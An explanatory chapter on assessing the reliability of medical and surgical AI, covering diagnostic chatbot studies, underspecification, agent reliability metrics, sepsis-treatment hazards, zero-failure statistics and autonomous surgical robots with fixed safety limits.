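Models have also done well on cases from real patients, not just actors. Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors on 76 emergency cases, using only text. The model's diagnosis was exactly or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors. A patient's notes contain much of what a doctor noticed during the examination, so a model may be able to use those observations well once someone has written them down.

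None of the eight studies lists surgeons among its doctors. Weiman and Behrman cite a 2025 study in which 21 thoracic surgeons clearly outperformed four chatbots on ten complex written cases. Newer chatbots might do better. But the surgeons also had only text, so their advantage must have come from something other than touch or sight.

Models may also have more difficulty when the facts change partway through a case. The same comment describes SCT-Bench, a test in which a model must decide how new and sometimes conflicting information should change a diagnosis or treatment. A model with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions can still do badly on it. The test is closer than those questions to what a surgeon faces when bile appears in the wrong place, although the model is told the new fact and doesn't have to notice it.

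A doctor who suspects an inflamed gallbladder presses under the patient's right ribs and asks for a deep breath. If pain makes the patient stop mid-breath, inflammation is more likely. A chatbot can use that result only after someone has examined the patient and typed it in.

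## Why learned failures are hard to predict, and how many cases reveal a rare one

If a hospital knew which patients a system would get wrong, it could treat them without the system. People often call learned systems too unpredictable for this, but they use the word for three different problems, some of which rule-specified systems also have.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Sometimes the output varies between runs on the same input. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't remove all the variation, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. *Beyond accuracy*, from July 2026, ran 12 language models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another, so a tester who ran them only once could have ranked them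 among the best.

The same thing happens with computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that one strong agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On roughly 42% of tasks, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

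The duct alarm should have little of this problem, because a trained image network does the same arithmetic each time it receives the same frame. A written rule also gives the same output for the same inputs, but it can look random to a user who can't see that an input has changed, as when the drug-classification service behind the aspirin alert failed after a restart.

A second meaning is that a medically trivial change in the input flips the output. Written rules do this at every threshold. A rule that treats a blood pressure below 55 as dangerous sounds an alarm at 54 but not at 55, though the patient's condition is practically the same. Anyone can read the rule and see where the flip will occur, but a learned system may flip where nobody can predict, as ChatGPT Health did when normal blood results made it stop showing a crisis helpline. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language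 models on a graduate economics exam with an irrelevant detail added to the problems. The detail hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated as easy, so a model's own rating is a poor guide to where it is safe.

People also call a failure unpredictable when nobody listed it in advance, which happens with both kinds of system. Nobody at the organisation with the smoking alert foresaw a varenicline nasal spray, and nobody foresaw that asthma would seem to protect people from pneumonia. A reviewer can at least go through a written rule's finite set of conditions one at a time and ask how each could be wrong, whereas a network has no such list.

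### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even a network's builders can't tell from an ordinary test score how it will behave on unusual cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces part of the problem to how training works. Many different sets of parameters give about the same low error, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten. The random starting values, which engineers set with a number called the seed, affect which set training produces. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

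If the duct alarm's training videos contain no exceptions to the clip-applier shortcut described earlier, one network might base its score on the triangle and another on the clip applier. Both would get the same test result, and their scores would differ only when a surgeon brought in the clip applier too early.

This fault differs somewhat from the ink on the moles. In that invented training set, ink carried extra information about the diagnosis, so any well-fitted network would have used it. Here the two clues are equally good, and which one the network uses depends on chance. Better fitting wouldn't help, because nothing in the training data favours the right clue.

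D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on pixelated ones.

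They found the same pattern in two medical systems. In one, ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point for their final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera didn't seem to explain this. The probabilities from two of the networks were similarly accurate for all four familiar camera types but clearly differed in accuracy for the new one.

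The other system predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 versions on hospital records, and the versions scored nearly the same. Then they altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. In two versions that differed only in their random seed, the changes flipped many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times in each version.

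If a manufacturer retrains a product, it may make errors on different patients even if its overall accuracy stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that stress-testing one trained model on deliberately unusual inputs doesn't establish how others made in the same way will perform. A committee can ask whether the version in the test report is the one it would install. It can also ask the maker to train several copies with different random seeds and report how much their results differ on inflamed gallbladders or with an unfamiliar camera.

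These experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, but researchers still find the problem in medicine. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that differences between seeds can undermine claims that one medical imaging model is better than another. Developers may be able to remove an unwanted dependence without losing ordinary accuracy. In a preliminary test by D'Amour and colleagues, a kidney model trained without the time of day predicted just as well. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) takes a related approach to a prostate cancer model. It identifies where the predicted risk moves in a direction clinicians wouldn't expect, and studies what happens when their expectations are added to the training.

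### Errors on cases that people find easy

The machine can fail in cases that a surgeon finds easy and might expect it to manage. She therefore can't rely on watching it closely in a badly inflamed abdomen and relaxing otherwise.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking text. The researchers estimated how likely people thought they were to fail each item. For addition, for example, they based the estimate on how many times a person has to carry a digit. They also worded every question in 15 different ways.

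The models got more answers wrong as the items got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to errors. But with few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on the easier science questions, the models made errors at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on items of medium or high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then get it right when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

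The early models often gave no usable answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, which is harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' outputs and found that people reliably caught the errors in very few combinations of task and difficulty. Most of these people weren't experts, so doctors checking medical answers might do better.

These results describe models that are now out of date, and the study left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques. More recent evidence comes mainly from word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easily. Models can also succeed where people fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used Dutch word puzzles, most models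 did better on items that people found easier, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. The researchers examined these items and found no single cause.

Surgery is very different from puzzles, but there is reason to expect a similar mismatch. A gallbladder is hard for a surgeon when scar tissue hides the ducts, whereas it is hard for a network when the picture differs from the training footage, even if only by a slight colour tint the surgeon wouldn't notice. She could therefore relax during an operation in which the network is unreliable.

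A second model isn't necessarily an independent check on the first. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, from September 2026, found near-perfect scores overall, but on the hardest questions models from different companies gave identical wrong answers. The models may have learned the same associations or been trained on some of the same text.

A task's demands might predict errors better than its difficulty for humans does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each task's demands on 18 scales, then uses the ratings to predict whether a given model will succeed on new tasks. The approach is promising for language models, but a hospital would need to see it work on surgical cases before relying on it.

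### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Most published tests report one accuracy figure from one run, so readers can't tell whether an agent would succeed on the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four properties from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks that involved looking things up on the web and working with files, and at each of 26 tasks that simulated an airline's customer service desk.

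| Property | What the researchers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs gave the same result by similar steps and at similar cost | Results varied in all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up after tool faults, changes of data format and rewording | Most models coped with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
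| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success | Average confidence became more realistic, but models often couldn't tell which tasks they would fail |
| Safety | How often agents broke set rules, and how badly | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common fault |

They scored the consistency of results on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which makes sense because an agent that always fails at a task is easier to plan around than one that fails now and then.

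An agent's confidence can be accurate on average without showing which cases need checking. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 70% on each of 100 tasks, and it gets 70 right. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help anyone find the 30 failures. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while the combined reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended ones. The score is an average, and other researchers could reasonably choose different components. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded safety from it because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

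None of the tasks was medical, 26 is a small number, and a language model judged which rules the agents had broken. The paper corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so figures quoted from that preprint may be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is also always consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Until models reach it, improving their accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability. Two agents that are both right 90% of the time can still be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks, its owner can keep those tasks away from it, but the owner can't do this if the agent fails on a different tenth every day.

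Five runs are enough to reveal an agent whose results often vary, but far too few to reveal rare failures. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of completing five runs without a failure.

### Counting the failures that doctors can name

If doctors can describe a rare failure beforehand, they don't have to wait for it to turn up by chance. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes such failures beforehand for a learned system that recommends sepsis treatment.

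Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally followed something close to a written rule. They aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 mmHg, give fluid into a vein until it no longer helps, then add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A learned system called the AI Clinician instead bases its advice on past patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system was trained on 17,083 intensive care patients using reinforcement learning, which favours choices that lead to a reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care. For every four-hour block, the system sorts a patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid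 and of vasopressor.

Festor and colleagues asked expert clinicians which recommendations would be plainly dangerous, and settled on two ways of giving too little treatment and two of giving too much. They wrote each as a condition a computer could check, then searched 984,269 recorded decision points for moments when the hazard could arise. The table shows how often the human clinicians had made the dangerous choice.

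| Hazard | Decision points where it could arise | Times clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure (below 55), but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure (above 95), but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Adequate blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

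Overall, clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 points, and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. It did better than the clinicians on three of the hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table, which had by far the fewest decision points, could have been due to chance.

The researchers then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for each dangerous choice and trained the system again. The new version made 18,929 dangerous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians but only about 6% fewer than the original. A penalty discourages a choice during training but doesn't forbid it. Eliminating the remaining dangerous recommendations would require a fixed limit on what the system can recommend.

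The human figures suggest that these definitions count many reasonable decisions as unsafe. Clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, and they did so more often in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues compared the recommendations with old records and didn't assess what happened to patients after "unsafe" decisions, so a lower count of such decisions doesn't prove that the system would have prevented any harm.

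Low blood pressure has no agreed definition either, so they repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs and saw the same pattern. They also name hazards they left out, such as quickly giving a large amount of fluid to someone with heart failure, and call their method "necessary but not sufficient".

The makers of the duct alarm could start with one failure, in which the alarm stays silent while a clip applier closes on a duct before the triangle has been cleared. They would need to define "closes on", collect videos of clip appliers closing on ducts too early, and count how often the alarm stayed silent. They should report that count as a share of those dangerous moments, since most surgeons don't clip too early and a share of all operations would look reassuringly small.

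### What a run of clean operations can show

Failures that nobody has anticipated can only turn up in use or in tests on ordinary cases. If a system's failure rate is *p* and operations are independent, the chance that it completes one operation without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it completes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

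(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Clean operations in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought this rule to surgeons' attention when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting series with no complications. One of their examples was a cut common bile duct. They recommend 3/*n* only for more than 30 cases. With eight cases, it gives 38% instead of the exact 31%.

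Eight operations without a failure therefore can't rule out that a system fails in nearly one patient in three, though they don't make such a rate likely. Trials of surgical robots can be this small, as the next section describes. Showing that the injury rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is within the range of bile duct injury rates for human surgeons, takes about 1,000 operations without an injury.

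Even 1,000 operations may not be enough. A system with a true injury rate of 3 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing them without an injury, but a system ten times safer would still have about a one-in-four chance of causing at least one. If one injury does occur, the upper limit on the injury rate becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the makers need nearly 1,600 operations to support the same claim.

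Testing alone is impractical for showing that the rarest failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. The FAA also requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, so engineers can examine how the software works as well as how often it has failed.

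### When the limit doesn't hold

The calculation depends on what counts as a separate case. A thousand video frames from ten patients are much closer to ten cases than to a thousand, because a network that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next correctly too. The sepsis study's 984,269 decision points come from a database of a little over 60,000 intensive care admissions, so they aren't 984,269 independent tests.

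The test cases also have to resemble the ones the system will be used on. Surgeons understandably try a new device on straightforward patients first. Suppose a robot injures a duct in 1 of every 1,000 planned operations and in 20 of every 1,000 with severe inflammation. It could easily complete 1,000 planned operations without an injury, and its makers would claim a rate below 3 in 1,000. If the hospital then used it on a mixture with 30% severe inflammation, the actual rate would be 6.7 in 1,000. The makers' calculation was correct for planned operations, but the limit doesn't hold after this distribution shift, and testing more planned operations wouldn't fix that. D'Amour and colleagues describe an ordinary test result as a kind of contract that covers only future cases from the same source.

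The system also has to stay the same. The count of clean operations restarts at zero with each new version unless there is good evidence that the update couldn't have affected the failure in question. A reviewer may be able to show this for a written rule by comparing the old and new conditions, but it is much harder for a retrained network. Networks with almost equal scores can still make different mistakes, as the kidney models did.

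Finally, someone has to notice the failures. Surgeons often don't recognise a bile duct injury while operating, so an operation shouldn't count as free of injury until enough time has passed for one to become apparent.

### Using other evidence

Some statisticians think the limit is too pessimistic because it ignores everything known before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should combine the test with earlier evidence, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If evidence from similar devices deserved as much weight as 100 clean operations, a test of eight more clean operations would give an upper limit of about 2.7%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the earlier evidence, so it is justified only if the devices really are similar. Similarity is easier to defend for a new model of a mechanical stapler than for a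 retrained network.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several upper limits gives a more pessimistic result than intended. Suppose a robot performs five steps in each of 300 operations and never fails. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for each step, and adding the five gives 5%. But all 300 operations had no failures, so the limit for a whole operation is also 1%.

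Listing suspected hazards in advance can greatly reduce the number of operations needed to find a rare failure. Suppose one patient in 500 has a certain arrangement of the ducts, and the system fails on half of these patients. This causes one failure per 1,000 operations, so testers who took patients as they came would need about 3,000 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they suspected the arrangement and collected ten cases of it, they would have a 99.9% chance. The ten cases can be recordings if the system only gives warnings, but a robot changes what it sees by moving the tissue, so it would have to operate on realistic specimens. If nobody thought to collect cases of the arrangement, testers would still need about 3,000 operations.

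## Surgical robots: engineered, learned, and learned within fixed limits

A closed-loop test, in which a robot's actions affect its later inputs, can show how the robot handles the results of its own movements, which recorded video can't. Researchers have run such tests on three surgical robots that divide the work very differently between engineered and learned parts. STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sewed bowel in live pigs in a 2022 study, mainly using engineered planning. SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2025, learned steps of gallbladder removal by imitation and performed them on eight pig specimens. In September 2026, a group in Seoul reported on a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits, using a learned policy within fixed limits.

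| | STAR | SRT-H | Seoul robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3D endoscope; near-infrared camera that follows markers on the bowel | Endoscope; cameras near the instrument tips | Endoscope; position of each instrument; the surgeon's keypress for the current phase |
| Written parts | Stitch planning, collision checks, rule for replanning | Division of the work into 17 subtasks | Limits on joints, position and electrosurgery |
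| Learned parts | Detecting pauses in breathing | Choice of the next step; movements | Movements; requests to fire electrosurgery |
| Tested on | Artificial bowel; four live pigs | Pig gallbladders outside the body | Simulator; rabbit cadavers; four live rabbits |
| When something goes wrong | The operator adjusts the tool and repeats the stitch | The policy tries to correct itself | A limit stops the robot and the surgeon takes over |

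### Sewing bowel to a plan

After removing a piece of bowel, surgeons have to sew the two open ends together so that nothing leaks. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the STAR robot does this through keyhole openings, with one arm holding a motorised suturing tool and another holding the cameras.

1. The team places markers on the corners of the bowel, which the near-infrared camera can follow through blood and thin tissue.
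2. The system waits for a pause in the animal's breathing, when the bowel is still, and measures the shape of its surface.
3. It calculates two ways of spacing the stitches and discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue.
4. The operator chooses between even spacing and even spacing with extra stitches at the corners.
5. The robot places one stitch, an assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.
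6. The robot measures the surface again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm from where the plan expects it, the system asks the operator to approve a new plan.

If a stitch lands in the wrong place, an engineer can check the markers, the measured surface, the plan and the tool in turn. The design also leaves the choice of tissue to people, because the robot sews between markers they have already placed on the bowel.

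The learned part, a neural network, only decides whether the bowel is still, based on how the markers moved over the last two seconds. The team trained it on 9,294 labelled examples from operations on live pigs, then tested it on artificial bowel at different distances and angles, where it was right 92% of the time. Two versions of a hand-tuned alternative, which applied a threshold to the change between successive images, were right 76% and 48% of the time. The threshold was sensitive to lighting and distance. The network still scored 90% on samples from live pigs, so here the learned component was more robust than the hand-tuned one.

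STAR usually failed by missing a stitch or not passing it through both layers of tissue. The operator then shifted the tool slightly and told the robot to repeat the stitch. Saeidi and colleagues say the robot completed more than 83% of the suturing without this help, compared with 58% for an earlier version that worked on bowel held outside the body. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, a review, reports that 66% of stitches in live animals were correct at the first attempt. The 83% figure may come from the tests on artificial bowel.

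According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, STAR placed its needle and spaced its stitches more consistently in four pigs than expert surgeons did. But the finished seams included the operator's corrections, so they can't show how well the robot would have sewn alone.

### Clipping and cutting by imitation

SRT-H has no calculated plan that an engineer could check before the robot moves. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having two levels, one that plans in language and one that turns images into movement. The upper level gives an instruction such as "apply first clip", and the lower level uses that instruction and the images to choose the movement.

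The training data came from a research version of the da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon controls from a console. It consists of 16,506 recorded episodes of pig gallbladder surgery, averaging about four seconds each and totalling about 18 hours. In some episodes, the operator recovers from a bad position. These recoveries matter because small mistakes can build up in imitation learning. If the instrument drifts a few millimetres from where a surgeon would have held it, the camera shows a view that flawless demonstrations don't contain. The policy's next movement is then less reliable and may take the instrument further away.

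SRT-H's builders also tested a version without the cameras near the instrument tips. It succeeded in seven of nine attempts on the real robot: three of three at placing the first clip, two of three at placing the third clip, and two of three at cutting the cystic duct. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* that such cameras are often impractical in keyhole surgery, so this version is closer to what most hospitals could use.

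Testing on pig tissue is slow and expensive, so Zbinden and colleagues built a learned simulator, a video model that generates the next pictures from the current picture and the robot's intended movements. The policy responds to the generated pictures, and the cycle repeats. In nine simulated attempts at the same three steps, the endoscope-only version of SRT-H succeeded eight times. The faults in the remaining attempt included the scissors missing the duct, or grabbing and cutting the wrong tube. These faults occurred in generated video, so they aren't evidence that the real robot ever cut the wrong tube, but testers now know to look for them.

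On a larger set of suturing tasks, the simulator's success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher than the real robot's. Sometimes a simulated needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. When the researchers trained the simulator only on successful attempts, the gap grew to about 33 points. A committee that receives simulated results should therefore ask whether the simulator's training included failures and how its predictions compared with real attempts.

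### Training the Seoul robot

SRT-H's demonstrations had to come from a robot, but surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and nobody records their movements. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) set out to record them in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. The paper is a preprint, and several of its authors, including the lead author, are affiliated with the Seoul company Rosota.

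A keyhole instrument passes through a trocar, a tube in the abdominal wall. It can tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in and out. The group built a small logger that clips onto the instrument's shaft outside the body. A motion sensor records tilt and roll, a magnetic sensor records how far the jaw is open, and a distance sensor points down the shaft at the trocar. The depth of the instrument then follows from

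depth = length of shaft from logger to tip − distance from logger to trocar

In the first version of the logger, depth readings arrived about a third of a second late, while tilt and roll readings were only a fortieth of a second late. The researchers measured each delay using a robot arm whose position they knew, and shifted the recordings to correct for it. A policy trained with this correction lifted the appendix safely in 13 of 16 simulated attempts, compared with three for the same design trained without it.

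The policy receives the endoscope picture and each instrument's tilt, roll and depth. It returns the next 1.6 seconds of movement for both instruments, the jaw openings, and a request to switch on or off electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. A policy that also received the current jaw opening learned to keep closing the jaw just because it was already closed, so the researchers left that input out. Shortcuts of this kind also caused errors in the mole and X-ray models.

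The policy's inputs cover only the last 0.2 seconds, too short a span to show how far the operation has progressed. A separate learned recogniser was supposed to supply the current phase: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting.

### Better on recordings, worse in motion

Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs, with 16 attempts each, in a physics simulator they had built from scans of a rabbit's abdominal organs. The designs differed partly in how much of the vision network was retrained. This network had already learned general visual features from other images. Engineers can freeze its parameters or "unfreeze" some of its blocks (groups of layers) so that training on surgery changes them too.

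| Blocks unfrozen | Average error on recorded data | Attempts with a trocar violation, out of 16 | Attempts that completed the approach without a violation, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

A trocar violation meant that the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the trocar, for instance because the policy pushed too hard on tissue. Unfreezing more blocks steadily reduced the error on recorded data, from 0.152 to 0.142, but raised the share of attempts with a violation from 6% to 69%. Choosing the design with the lowest error on recorded data would therefore have meant choosing the most dangerous of the five.

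The recorded-data test compares the policy's predictions with what the surgeon did next from positions the surgeon had reached, so it doesn't measure what the policy would do from positions its own mistakes had led to. With more adjustable parameters, the network can probably match the recordings more closely but learn fewer general features that help in new positions, although the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause. The correction for sensor delays showed the same mismatch, because the policy trained without it had the lower error on the recorded data.

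Counting violations isn't enough to choose a design either, because a policy that never moves would have none. The group chose the design with one unfrozen block, which completed the approach most often. With only 16 attempts per design, the difference between one violation and three could be due to chance, but the difference between one and 11 is very unlikely to be.

### Four rabbits in one day

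For the live operations, the researchers retrained the chosen design from scratch. A surgeon operated on four live rabbits with loggers on the instruments, producing 1,003 recorded demonstrations. The team removed those with sensor faults, missing information or irrelevant content, which left 849 lasting 135 minutes in total. In most of these, the surgeon pressed the electrosurgery pedal with the current off so that the same appendix could be used for many rehearsals. The surgeon cut with live current only once per animal, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations show how tissue responds when the current cuts it.

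The robot then operated on four other rabbits in one day. Each time, the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed control to the policy, and pressed a key to set each phase. The surgeon could take back control at any time. In three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the final cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds in those three rabbits.

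In the fourth rabbit's operation, the robot's left arm was in an awkward joint position at hand-over. A hand-written rule about joint limits stopped the robot before the policy had moved anything, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities.

The fourth operation doesn't show how well the policy would have performed, but it does count against the system as a whole, since a hospital would be buying the arms and their limits along with the policy. By the previous section's calculation, three policy-controlled operations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 63%, and even no failures on all eight of SRT-H's specimens couldn't rule out 31%. If the fourth rabbit counts as a failure of the whole Seoul system, the upper limit on that system's failure rate is about 75%.

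The surgeon had to set the phase because the learned recogniser didn't work with the endoscope used in these operations. Its output matched the surgeon's phase on only 24.6% of control steps, about the rate expected from picking one of the four phases at random. It had already failed on the rabbit cadavers, where it typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. Yee and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the training images and those from the new camera, like the one Renz-Kiefel and colleagues measured between hospitals.

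A hand-written rule probably made the recogniser's errors worse. The phases of the operation always come in the same order, so the engineers allowed the recogniser's answer to move forward but never back. The rule is sensible if the recogniser only wavers occasionally, but if it reports the cutting phase too early, it can't correct itself. In the simulator, a recogniser trained on the demonstration videos reduced the number of safe, complete approaches from 13 of 16 to four. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. Without the keypress, the policy would have received the wrong phase most of the time while controlling a live electrosurgical instrument.

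### What a fixed limit can guarantee

On held-back recordings, the Seoul policy had a false-firing rate of 1.9%, meaning that it sometimes requested current when the surgeon hadn't used it. The engineers therefore placed five conditions between a request and the current. All five must hold:

1. The policy's output for electrosurgery is above a set threshold.
2. The policy makes the request twice in a row.
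3. The jaw of the cutting instrument is closed.
4. The system is armed.
5. The operator's interlock, a separate safety switch, permits firing.

The first two conditions depend on the policy's own output. They stop a single stray request, but not a mistake that lasts longer than two steps. The third depends on a measurement of the instrument, and the last two let people keep the current off, regardless of what the policy requests.

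If the measurement is accurate and the software runs as written, the current can't start while the jaw is open, however badly the policy has learned. This holds even for animals, lighting and anatomy that nobody tested, because the condition doesn't use the image. The five yes-or-no conditions are also easy to check, because they have only 32 combinations.

The records from the three operations are consistent with the design. Current flowed for a total of 10.8 seconds, and the jaw was closed in all 108 readings taken during that time. A similar limit on position would stop the robot if the shaft strayed more than 5 mm from the trocar. Under the policy, the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm. It exceeded 5 mm on the same day, but only while a person was steering the robot.

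Engineers can write similar limits on force, speed or the region an instrument may enter. All of them restrict quantities that a sensor can measure, so they can't specify that the jaw must hold the right tissue. All five conditions can be met whether a closed jaw holds the appendix, a loop of bowel or nothing at all.

Mazza and colleagues saw a mild version of this with a robot that holds bowel for a surgeon. In two of 15 attempts on pig bowel, it grasped two loops instead of one and still completed the pull. This error would not have triggered a limit on jaw position, and it might not have triggered a limit on force.

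In gallbladder surgery, an engineer might prevent the clip applier from closing outside a small region around the planned spot. But the ducts move when someone pulls on the gallbladder, so a region fixed in space can end up in the wrong place. STAR's markers solve this problem by moving with the tissue, provided that a person has put them on the correct structure. If a surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and marked it, the robot would accurately clip the wrong duct.

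A rule that the clip applier may close only on the cystic duct would need a component that recognises the duct, and that component would have to be learned. The rule would be no more reliable than the recogniser, and the Seoul phase recogniser, also a learned component, did badly with a new camera. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon could make this judgement, because they were watching the picture and pressed the key that began the cutting phase. The next section considers whether supervising surgeons reliably catch such errors.

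Stopping can also harm the patient. The joint-limit rule stopped the fourth operation before the instruments had done anything, so the surgeon lost little by taking over. But a robot that stops halfway through cutting an artery leaves it bleeding, and one that freezes while holding tissue under tension may tear it when the patient moves. For every limit, a committee can ask what the robot does after it stops, and whether anyone has tested that at the point in the operation where stopping is most dangerous.

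### Without the blue drape

The Seoul team operated on all four rabbits in one day with the same equipment, so their results provide little evidence about other conditions. Two studies from 2026 deliberately changed the conditions.

Mazza and colleagues built a system in which the surgeon points at a piece of bowel with one instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel, pulls it straight and holds it there. They trained the policy on 120 demonstrations with artificial bowel, and it used only the endoscope's images. In familiar conditions it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The researchers then made five attempts with each of four changes: a section of bowel that was new to the policy, very dim light, artificial fat covering part of the view, and a slightly different camera angle. The policy succeeded in 13 of these 20 attempts.

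With so few attempts, chance could explain the drop from 17 to 13. The pooled figure also doesn't show which change lowered the score, and a policy that failed every time in dim light could still have scored 15. On real pig bowel, without further training, the tested policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts. One failure was complete, and the other two were the double grasps. After the researchers added 50 demonstrations from varied camera angles, the policy succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts from angles it hadn't trained on. So varied training data can help a good deal with a change the builders foresaw. In early trials on live pigs, for which Mazza and colleagues give no success rate, the policy sometimes failed to grasp the bowel because it lacked depth information.

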